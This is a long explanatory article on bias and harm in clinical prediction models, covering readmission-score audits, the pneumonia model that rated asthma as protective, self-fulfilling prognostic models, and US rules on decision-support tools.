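Programs like Kaiser's use a score to choose whom to help, so patients lose out if the score misses their group more often than others. Hospitals had used LACE and the HOSPITAL score for years, but in 2022 a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University could find no study that compared either score's performance across racial or income groups. Several members of that team then made the comparison in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024), using 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019.

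### How the audit worked

The data came from state databases that track patients across hospitals, so a readmission to a different hospital in the same state still counted. The team compared Black patients with white patients, and patients from the poorest quarter of postal codes with everyone else.

It tested LACE with the usual threshold of 10. The databases contain no blood results, so the team calculated the HOSPITAL score without hemoglobin and sodium. The third model was Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure, which is related to the models used to set penalties but broader, and uses age and more than 100 other variables. The team removed the hospital's part of the formula, leaving only each patient's own risk, and applied the model only to general medical patients. They ran it once with Medicare's published coefficients and once after refitting it to half of each state's data.

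The Medicare model has no standard threshold for flagging patients, so the team chose the threshold with the lowest sum of the false negative and false positive rates. It flags far more patients than the LACE threshold does.

### Error rates by race and income

The table shows the share of readmitted patients each model missed (false negatives) and the share of other patients it flagged (false positives).

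| Model and state | False negatives, white / Black | False positives, white / Black | False negatives, other / low income | False positives, other / low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% / 63% | 11% / 16% | 71% / 65% | 11% / 15% |
| LACE, Florida | 71% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 70% / 64% | 12% / 16% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% / 69% | 10% / 12% | 75% / 69% | 10% / 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% / 59% | 12% / 14% | 71% / 64% | 11% / 14% |
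| Medicare model, Maryland | 34% / 24% | 43% / 54% | 32% / 26% | 45% / 51% |
| Medicare model, Florida | 47% / 28% | 34% / 47% | 44% / 38% | 35% / 40% |
| Medicare model refitted, Maryland | 31% / 26% | 31% / 35% | 30% / 27% | 31% / 35% |
| Medicare model refitted, Florida | 41% / 28% | 30% / 38% | 40% / 35% | 31% / 34% |

In every row, the models missed a larger share of the white and higher-income patients who returned, and wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black and low-income patients who did not return.

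Refitting the Medicare model to local data made it more accurate and narrowed most of the gaps. In Maryland, its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and the racial gap in false positives fell from 11 percentage points to 4. In Florida, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.69, and the gap fell from 13 points to 8. Some of the change may come from the refitted model's new threshold.

Racial gaps in false negatives were generally wider in Florida than in Maryland. In Florida, 17.1% of Black patients and 13.9% of white patients had an unplanned readmission, compared with 12.8% and 11.1% in Maryland. The states differ in many ways, including that Maryland sets hospital prices for all insurers and Florida has not expanded Medicaid. The audit can't show which of these differences explain the wider gaps.

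Gaps also varied widely between hospitals in the same state, so a hospital can't rely on its state's average. They tended to be smaller in hospitals with a larger share of Black patients. A small gap is not always a good sign, because a model can make equal errors for two groups that are both getting poor care. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, patients of both races had above-average readmission rates.

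### What a LACE flag meant for each group

The error rates seem to suggest that LACE overstates Black patients' risk. Another comparison the published figures allow is to count what happened to every 1,000 patients discharged in Maryland.

| Per 1,000 discharges | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, returned | 31 | 47 |
| Flagged, did not return | 98 | 139 |
| Not flagged, returned | 80 | 80 |
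| Not flagged, did not return | 791 | 734 |

LACE flagged 129 white patients and 186 Black patients. About 24% of the flagged white patients and about 25% of the flagged Black patients were readmitted, so a flag indicated nearly the same risk for both groups. LACE also missed about 80 readmissions per 1,000 discharges in each group. White patients had the higher false negative rate because fewer of them were readmitted overall, so the missed readmissions made up a larger share of their total.

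In Florida, the same calculation gives 27% for flagged white patients and 32% for flagged Black patients. LACE may therefore have understated Black patients' risk there, even though their false positive rate was higher. Alternatively, more of the flagged Black patients may have had scores far above 10.

Wang and colleagues write that LACE overestimated readmissions, especially for Black patients, because it flagged more patients than were readmitted. But the number of flags depends on where the hospital sets the threshold, so it isn't a forecast of the number of readmissions. The paper's other evidence on calibration is the Brier score, which normally averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome. In both states, every model's Brier score matches its overall error rate to two decimal places, as would happen if the team had calculated the scores from yes-or-no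 flags instead of probabilities. The finding that the HOSPITAL score was the best calibrated is therefore unreliable, but this doesn't affect the false negative and false positive rates.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a perfectly calibrated score can have very different error rates in two groups. Suppose a score correctly gives every patient a readmission risk of either 10% or 30%, and the hospital flags only the patients at 30%. In group A, 12% of patients are readmitted, compared with 18% in group B.

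| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (30% risk) | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged, returned | 30 | 120 |
| Not flagged (10% risk) | 900 | 600 |
| Not flagged, returned | 90 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 90 / 120 = 75% | 60 / 180 = 33% |
| False positive rate | 70 / 880 = 8% | 280 / 820 = 34% |

Two patients with the same risk get the same score, whichever group they belong to. But the score misses a much larger share of the patients who are readmitted in group A, and wrongly flags a much larger share of the patients who are not readmitted in group B. The error rates differed in the same direction in Maryland and Florida, where Black patients had the higher readmission rates.

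The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. If *p* is a group's readmission rate and *v* is the share of its flagged patients who return, then

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − false negative rate).

If two groups have the same *v* but different readmission rates, they can't have both the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate, unless the score flags none of the patients who return or raises no false alarms. A hospital therefore has to choose which of these measures to make equal across groups.

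In this example, the hospital could make the false negative rates match by flagging another 500 patients from group A, all at 10% risk. This would reduce that group's false negative rate to 33% but raise its false positive rate to 59%. The hospital could instead remove 250 flags from group B, but this would help no one, and 75 people who were going to be readmitted would lose their follow-up calls.

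Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing racial bias in healthcare predictive models*, applied the same models to 2.4 million Maryland discharges and varied the thresholds to see how they affected these gaps. Changing the thresholds involved trade-offs between fairness and overall performance, and the team judged all the default thresholds reasonable. Having the smallest gap isn't enough reason for a hospital to choose a threshold. A threshold so high that the score flags nobody would be useless, yet it would eliminate the gaps by giving both groups a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%.

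### Help or burden

If a flag brings a follow-up call, a false negative is worse than a false positive, because a patient who will be readmitted gets no help, while a false positive only takes staff time for a call the patient may not have needed. By this standard, white patients did worse under LACE in Maryland, because the score did not flag 72% of those who were readmitted.

False positives matter more when being flagged burdens the patient. If nursing homes used LACE to turn away patients it scored as likely to be readmitted, they would reject 16% of the Black patients who would not have been readmitted, compared with 11% of the white patients. The model would make the same errors, but a different group would be worse off. UnitedHealth's alleged use of nH Predict is a real example of a prediction that could cause patients to lose care.

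An error rate also says nothing about whether the help works, so a group that gets more flags doesn't necessarily get more benefit.

Wang and colleagues argue that the error rates can be misleading even when flagged patients get extra help. White and richer patients may go to the hospital more readily, including when their risk is low, which would make their returns harder to predict. Black and poorer patients may put off care or be unable to get it, so some of those who were flagged and did not return may have needed to. If a hospital responded to the high false positive rate by flagging fewer Black patients, it could take help away from people who are sicker on average.

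This explanation is plausible, but the audit had no data on patients who needed care and didn't get it. Differences in readmission rates would produce the same pattern even if everyone sought care equally readily, as the example of groups A and B shows.

### Where bias enters

Statistical tests can show that a score makes unequal errors but seldom show why. To help find the reasons, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) wrote 11 questions about a model's design, data, testing and use, published in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. They applied the questions to LACE, the HOSPITAL score and two other readmission models.

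One question is whether the predicted outcome is a good proxy for what patients need. Readmission measures hospital use, which depends on insurance, transport and willingness to seek care as well as on medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example of a bad proxy. It examined a commercial tool that predicted future health costs to choose patients for extra care. Less money tends to be spent on Black patients because they have more trouble getting care, so the tool gave them the same risk scores as white patients who were less sick. According to the checklist paper, this cut the number of Black patients chosen for extra care by more than half.

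An audit that compared the tool's predictions with actual costs could have found it accurate for both groups. The Maryland and Florida audit has a milder version of this weakness because it treats recorded readmissions as the truth.

Hospitals may also record the same illness or behavior differently in different groups. According to the checklist paper, Black and low-income patients are more likely to go to the emergency department for routine care. LACE counts those visits, so some of these patients may get points for lacking a regular doctor. But they may not get points for illnesses that nobody diagnosed. In both states, white patients had more recorded diagnoses per stay, while Black patients had longer stays and higher scores on the Charlson index of serious illnesses. LACE gives points for longer stays and higher Charlson scores, which helps explain why it flagged more Black patients.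 It does not include age, and Black patients were about 7 years younger on average in Maryland and 12 years younger in Florida.

Returns to other hospitals can also be missing from the data, especially for patients with unstable housing, work or insurance, who tend to get care in several places. The state databases solve much of this problem, but they miss readmissions in other states, and many Maryland patients get care across the state line. If 20 of the 139 Black patients counted as false alarms in the table had returned to a hospital in Washington, D.C., counting them correctly would lower the false positive rate from 16% to 14% and the false negative rate from 63% to 54%.

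Staff may respond to the same score differently for different patients. For one readmission model, the score matched enrollment in the prevention program for only 65% of patients. The checklist paper also describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants. Seeing a risk estimate lowered the probability of a jail sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones. A hospital therefore needs to check who got follow-up care as well as whom the score flagged.

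Using a checklist, the team rated LACE and the HOSPITAL score as having the most potential sources of bias among the four models, partly because they use so few inputs. Yet the HOSPITAL score had some of the smallest gaps in the later audit. These results are compatible because the checklist covers what could go wrong, while the audit measured how errors, judged against recorded readmissions, differed between groups.

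### Training a model to be fair

Developers can also try to remove unequal results while they train a model. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*. They predicted death in the hospital, stays of at least seven days and 30-day readmission, using 198,644 admissions to Stanford's hospitals and about 8.1 million from Optum, a database of insurance claims. They also predicted deaths and long stays among 26,170 intensive-care patients in MIMIC.

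Training normally adjusts a model to make its prediction error as small as possible. The team added a penalty for differences between groups, so that the model minimized

prediction error + *λ* × difference between groups.

A larger *λ* gives equality more weight and accuracy less. The team tried three definitions of equality across groups defined by race and ethnicity, sex or age:

- **Demographic parity:** every group gets the same spread of risk scores.
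- **Equalized odds:** scores have the same spread among patients who have the outcome in each group, and likewise among those who don't.
- **Equal opportunity:** this applies only to patients who have the outcome.

Demographic parity is a strange goal for predicting death, because it would require 25-year-olds and 80-year-olds to have the same average predicted risk. The other two definitions allow for different death rates, but they still limit how closely a model can match each patient's risk.

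The penalties meant to make the models fair made them less accurate and introduced differences in calibration, so the same predicted risk corresponded to different actual risks in different groups. The size of these effects varied between datasets, outcomes and definitions of fairness. A doctor who used such a model to discuss a patient's chance of survival could therefore give a misleading answer.

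Pfohl and colleagues conclude that no penalty of this kind can correct a badly chosen outcome or show whether a hospital's response to the score helps one group more than another. They urge researchers to study how hospitals use the model as well as the model itself. The later Johns Hopkins work similarly recommends comparing models on several measures, without demanding exact equality, and having clinicians and data scientists investigate large gaps together. It also advises against adding race as an input unless race is a biological or clinical risk factor for the outcome.

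### More recent audits

Two newer audits found smaller differences. Hilltop Institute's *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (2024) found no meaningful bias by race or sex in a model that gives monthly scores to traditional Medicare patients in a Maryland primary care program. The model predicts avoidable hospital events in general, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on readmission scores.

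Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, trained boosted-tree models on MIMIC-IV and compared errors across 16 groups defined by race, age, sex or insurance. The model missed 38.7% of the Black patients who were readmitted and 38.6% of the white patients. The largest gap between any two racial or ethnic groups was about 3 percentage points, within the study's limit of 10. Among both Black and white patients, about 29% of those flagged were readmitted.

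These results are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report false positive rates or readmission rates by group. By the formula above, if Black patients had a higher readmission rate, equal results on the two reported measures would mean they also had a higher false positive rate. The study used one Boston hospital's records, which don't include returns to other hospitals, so it could miss the unequal recording that the checklist describes. The model also used race as an input, and no hospital has tried it on current patients.

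### Federal rules on biased tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools," which include simple scores as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The Medicare readmission model uses age, so this duty would cover it if a hospital used it to guide care. LACE and the HOSPITAL score use none of these characteristics. The ban still applies to them, but the duty may not, even though the audit found unequal errors in both.

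These requirements still apply in late 2026. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the federal health department confirmed in a June notice that the rest remains in force (HHS, 2026).

The ban's reach is less clear when a tool has unequal effects that nobody intended. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for such effects, known as disparate impact, under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. HHS did not change the Section 1557 rule, but Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its protection against racial discrimination. Hospitals may now argue that a score that doesn't use race as an input is lawful regardless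 of its error rates, and regulators seem less likely to challenge them.

Since January 2025, another rule, HTI-1, has required companies that supply predictive tools in federally certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool. These cover who funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of demographic data and social factors among the required disclosures. The rule could affect most U.S. hospitals, because more than 96% of them use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

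That requirement is about to end. On October 26, 2026, ONC, the office that runs the certification program, finalized a rule called HTI-5, which removes the 31 disclosures and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as December 28. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, but ONC kept its plan to drop the AI disclosures.

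ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to nutrition labels. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools, so it mattered little that doctors seldom looked at the disclosures during care.

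That objection is strong, because researchers can do an audit like the one in Maryland and Florida only if they know what a model predicts and how it calculates its scores. LACE and the HOSPITAL score are public, so anyone can test them on hospital records. Most hospitals with predictive AI get models from their record supplier. To learn how such a model performs for Black or low-income patients, a hospital will have to ask for the information in its contract or measure the errors itself. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase agreements and require them again with each model update. Small independent hospitals may have little power to insist on this.

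## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The audits in Maryland and Florida measured how often each score mispredicted recorded readmissions, but a model can predict recorded outcomes correctly and still be dangerous to use. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was probably true of the patients in the data, because doctors had treated those with asthma quickly and intensively. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide who could stay out of the hospital, and sending asthma patients home would have denied them that care. The team noticed the problem before using the models on patients.

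### Choosing who could stay at home

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Treating mild cases at home would save money and be more comfortable for patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of finding these cases, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that generates if-then rules. It used records from 78 hospitals on 14,199 adults, about 11% of whom died.

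A model for this purpose has to be right almost every time it calls a patient low-risk, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) showed this with the rule-writing program. When the program counted missed deaths and false alarms equally, it classified 90% of 4,352 test patients correctly but gave a low-risk label to 422 of the 451 who died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, accuracy fell to 45%. That version called 35% of patients low-risk, and only 1% of those patients died, which the project's doctors considered acceptable.

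But that 1% was the death rate in the hospital. The database had no patients who had stayed at home, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they state, that a patient with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly sending some patients home would have tested this, but they considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would have gone without hospital care.

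### How the asthma rule came to light

The rule-writing program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked the project's doctors about it, they thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk, so most of these patients had probably been admitted straight to hospital or even to intensive care. People with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This explanation is plausible, but the accounts of the project don't describe any attempt to check it against the patients' records.

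The discovery led the team to decide against using the neural network on patients, although it was the project's most accurate model (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). On one dataset its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, although the gap was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The network had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have corrected that, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but could not know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home, and nobody could have seen this by looking at its roughly 600 weights.

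The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but the team could see its weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive or set it to zero.

Researchers could also fill part of the gap in the data by studying outpatients. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) describes a rule derived from 14,199 adult inpatients and tested on other groups, one of which included outpatients. Outpatient data show how people treated at home fared, though doctors had presumably sent home the patients they were least worried about.

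### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is easier to inspect. It calculates a patient's risk of death, *p*, from

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …,

where *b* sets the average risk and each *f* is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score. A few extra terms cover pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. A curve that adds 1 point takes a patient from the average risk of 11% to about 25%. Because the terms simply add up, a doctor can look at each one separately and change it without retraining the model.

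The model had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), so the team didn't have to give up accuracy to make it readable. Its asthma graph again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. The team could fix this by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

The graphs also showed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, and the team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive care. Patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, also had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked healthy.

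Editing a model this way still requires judgment. Deleting the asthma graph treats asthma patients as if they had average risk, although their doctors believed their risk was higher. Redrawing the graph requires an estimate of that higher risk, which can't be calculated from the hospital data. Removing asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem either, according to Caruana, and related inputs such as wheezing could pick up some of the same pattern.

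Experts can also correct only the graphs that look wrong to them. If good treatment had made a dangerous condition look only slightly dangerous, the graph would still show added risk, as experts expect, and they might not notice the error. Reviewing every graph may be impossible in a larger model, such as the team's 30-day readmission model, which had more than 4,000 terms.

### Why a low risk can be misleading

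Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer could reasonably keep the rule when estimating how many patients will survive, because asthma patients will continue to get the same care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know that person's risk both in the hospital and at home. These invented patients show the difference.

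| Patient | Risk of death in the hospital | Risk of death at home |
|---|---|---|
| Young, with mild pneumonia | 1% | 1% |
| Has asthma | 1% | 10% |
| Frail and 85 years old | 25% | 35% |

A model trained on hospital records would give the first two patients the same 1% risk. If a hospital sent home 100 patients of each type, nine more people would die, all of them with asthma.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call what an ordinary model predicts the risk "under current care," meaning the care patients received when the data were collected. In the simplest case, for one type of patient, this is

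risk under past care = *s* × risk with treatment + (1 − *s*) × risk without treatment,

where *s* is the share of those patients who were treated. If every asthma patient got intensive care, *s* is 1 and the risk without treatment has no effect on the prediction. A low predicted risk could then mean that the patient doesn't need treatment or that the treatment works very well.

Adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't necessarily help. van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people. For one woman taking blood pressure medicine, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing her entry to say she doesn't take the medicine lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This is no reason for her to stop, because doctors prescribe the medicine to people whose earlier high blood pressure has already put them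 at greater risk, and the model doesn't include that history.

Similarly, a model trained only on treated patients can't show how a patient would do without the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

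### Predicting the risk under each treatment

The alternative, called prediction under intervention, is to name the decision first and then estimate the patient's risk under each option. For pneumonia, the model would estimate the risk of death if the patient is admitted and the risk if the patient goes home.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar choice for liver transplants. A model could predict how long each patient would live without a transplant, which identifies the most urgent cases. Or it could predict survival without a transplant, with an immediate one and with a delayed one, which would also show who would benefit most. Kaiser's predicted benefit was an estimate of the second kind.

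As with Kaiser's model, the best data would come from randomized trials, but these are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Researchers who use ordinary hospital records instead have to make several assumptions:

- The records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors admitted patients who looked exhausted but didn't write that down, hospital care will look more dangerous than it is.
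- Some similar patients received each option. The Pittsburgh data fail this test because every patient was in the hospital.
- The way patients entered the data doesn't distort the comparison.
- The model doesn't adjust for consequences of the treatment, such as a blood oxygen level measured after a day of care.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, list several methods for making these estimates, including inverse probability weighting. Suppose that, out of 100 similar patients with pneumonia, doctors admitted 80 and sent 20 home. Researchers count each admitted patient as 1.25 people and each patient sent home as 5, so each group represents all 100. Doing this for every type of patient gives the two groups the same mix of recorded characteristics, and researchers can then compare their death rates.

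The weights also show where the data are too sparse for a reliable estimate. If only one of the 100 patients had gone home, that patient would count as 100 people, and the estimate would depend on whether that one patient survived. Weighting can't correct for factors missing from the records, and there is no way to tell from the records whether an important one is missing.

### How a harmful decision can raise a model's AUROC

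The Pittsburgh team found its problem by reading the rules. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a hospital can miss serious harm if it instead checks whether a model's predictions remain accurate in use. A model can be both harmful, meaning that acting on it makes outcomes worse than before for some group of patients, and self-fulfilling, meaning that its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it.

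For example, a hospital might treat 200 patients with the same effective drug. A score divides them into two groups of 100, and 40 patients in the high-risk group die, compared with 20 in the low-risk group. Doctors conclude that the drug isn't doing enough for the high-risk group and stop giving it to them, and deaths in that group rise to 60.

When a score has only two values, its AUROC is the average of the share of deaths that occur in the high-risk group and the share of survivors in the low-risk group. The last column of the table covers a different decision, in which doctors keep the drug and give the high-risk group an extra treatment that works.

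| | Before doctors use the score | Drug withdrawn from high-risk group | Extra treatment for high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in high-risk group | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Deaths in low-risk group | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of deaths in high-risk group | 40 / 60 = 67% | 60 / 80 = 75% | 20 / 40 = 50% |
| Share of survivors in low-risk group | 80 / 140 = 57% | 80 / 120 = 67% | 80 / 160 = 50% |
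| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When doctors withdraw the drug, 20 more patients die and the AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.71. The score separates the groups better because their death rates are now further apart. A manager who looked only at the AUROC would think the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern in a simple setting with two groups. If a treatment never makes either group worse off and doctors reserve it for the group with the better outlook, the AUROC can't fall. This is true whether the model ranked patients well or badly to begin with, so testing it on past patients offers no protection.

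Their own example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it keeps the therapy for those the model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited and continues treating those who don't, and the predicted survival gap widens.

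### How a successful warning can lower it

The extra treatment in the last column saves 20 lives, but it lowers the AUROC to 0.50, no better than guessing. The warning helped doctors decide whom to treat, and the treatment then removed the difference in risk that the score had detected. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would switch it off.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this could happen with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If staff respond with fluids and steroids that keep the patient's blood pressure up, the warning is recorded as a false alarm, and staff may then lose trust in the model.

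A change in AUROC can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on how doctors use the score and what they did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what the change means in each case, again assuming two groups.

| How doctors use the score | Who got the treatment before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only patients with the better outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
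| | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat only patients at higher risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration gives a clearer sign that something has changed. In the example, the model predicts that 40% of high-risk patients will die, but 60% die if doctors withdraw the drug and 20% die if they add the extra treatment. Good calibration doesn't prove that a model helps patients, however. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the treatment decisions can't have changed any group's outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as before, or the changes they made had no effect. That is a failure if the model was meant to prevent deaths, though not if it only forecasts how many beds will be free.

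### What happens after retraining

Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining a model on newer patients. In the example, retraining after the withdrawal would raise the predicted risk for the high-risk group from 40% to 60%. The predictions would then match the outcomes, which would remove the one remaining sign of harm.

In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Patients like this go without ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If the technology improves in the meantime, the hospital's records won't show that these patients could now survive.

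Retraining a model can also undo the benefit of its earlier warnings. After the extra treatment, both groups in the example have a 20% death rate, so a retrained model would no longer flag the high-risk group. If doctors then stopped the treatment, that group's death rate would return to 40%. This is the same mistake as the asthma rule, except that a model's warning, rather than a doctor's knowledge of asthma, prompted the treatment.

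*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, such as deaths after doctors withdrew treatment. This could slow the cycle, but it leaves less data to learn from. The remaining patients may also be unusual, because doctors who continue treatment despite a bad forecast may have seen some reason for hope.

A hospital could instead treat a group of patients without the model's recommendations and retrain the model on their outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that this is ethically problematic because some patients would go without a recommended treatment so that the hospital could collect data. Early discharges create a similar need for data, because the hospital never learns how those patients would have fared with a longer stay.

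Even a correct prediction that a patient will die can prevent doctors from learning whether treatment would have helped. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how the outcome comes about. If a prediction leads doctors to withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway, it does no harm in that case, but the death looks the same in the records as one that treatment could have prevented.

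### How to find out whether a model helps

Accuracy can't show whether a model benefits patients, so a hospital has to measure their outcomes. It can track treatments and deaths in each group of patients before and after it starts using the model, but other changes at the same time could explain any difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or units get the model, then compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar trial for the pneumonia models in 1997.

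Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed. They suggest recording how often staff act on a model's recommendations. If staff usually follow them and fewer patients deteriorate, a drop in the model's accuracy could be a sign that it is helping.

Regulators have given more attention to accuracy. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) reviewed guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency and found that the plans for monitoring models after launch mostly concerned how well the models predict.

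### How likely this is in practice

The proofs assume a much simpler setting than a real hospital. There are only two groups of patients, the mix of patients doesn't change, and before the hospital adopts the model, either everyone gets the treatment or no one does. Doctors then follow the score exactly. Real scores have many values, and doctors already treat some patients and not others, so a hospital can't use the table of AUROC changes to judge its own model. van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations and found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming unusually strong treatment effects, but the simulations used the same simple setting.

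The proofs and simulations show that this kind of harm is possible, but they don't show how common it is. The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical, and the neural network with the asthma problem was never used on patients. Doctors do sometimes treat patients less because of a poor forecast, though. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment, and some crisis plans would ration ventilators by predicted survival. If such a policy caused avoidable deaths, they could be hard to detect, because the model would have predicted them.

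In a British study of more than 17 million adults, current smokers appeared less likely than nonsmokers to die of Covid-19. The analysis had adjusted for lung disease and other conditions that smoking can cause, and this adjustment may have hidden some of smoking's harm. The researchers warned against treating this as cause and effect. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its plans to shield vulnerable people.

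## Alerts for patients at high risk of dying in New Jersey hospitals

A patient on an ordinary hospital ward can become dangerously ill within hours, and staff may not notice at first. Many US hospitals use software that checks patients' records for early signs that they are getting worse. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, made by Epic, its electronic health record supplier. When a patient's score gets high enough, the software alerts the hospital's rapid response team, a group with critical care training that can come to the bedside.

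RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 of its hospitals introduced the alerts. The study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 patients. It compared patients treated before and after the alerts were introduced, so something other than the alerts could explain part of the drop.

### What the index predicts

The index is a form of logistic regression with 31 inputs, including vital signs, lab results, nurses' assessments and age. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) explains that Epic trained it to predict two levels of deterioration. The first is a transfer to intensive care or an emergency call to a rapid response or resuscitation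 team within 12 hours, and the second is death within 38 hours. A high score is therefore a warning that a patient is getting worse, but most patients who get one survive. Even in New Jersey's high-risk group, more than three-quarters left the hospital alive.

A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk either. Byrd and colleagues checked the index's calibration at eight Midwestern hospitals and found that its risk estimates were consistently too high.

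RWJBarnabas began testing the index at its main hospital in 2023 and made adjustments because alerts went off too often. Becker's reports that RWJBarnabas settled on three levels: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. Only red alerts go to the rapid response team's phones, and each includes the main reason for the alert. The hospital chose to alert the team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor to avoid delays and save the nurse and doctor work.

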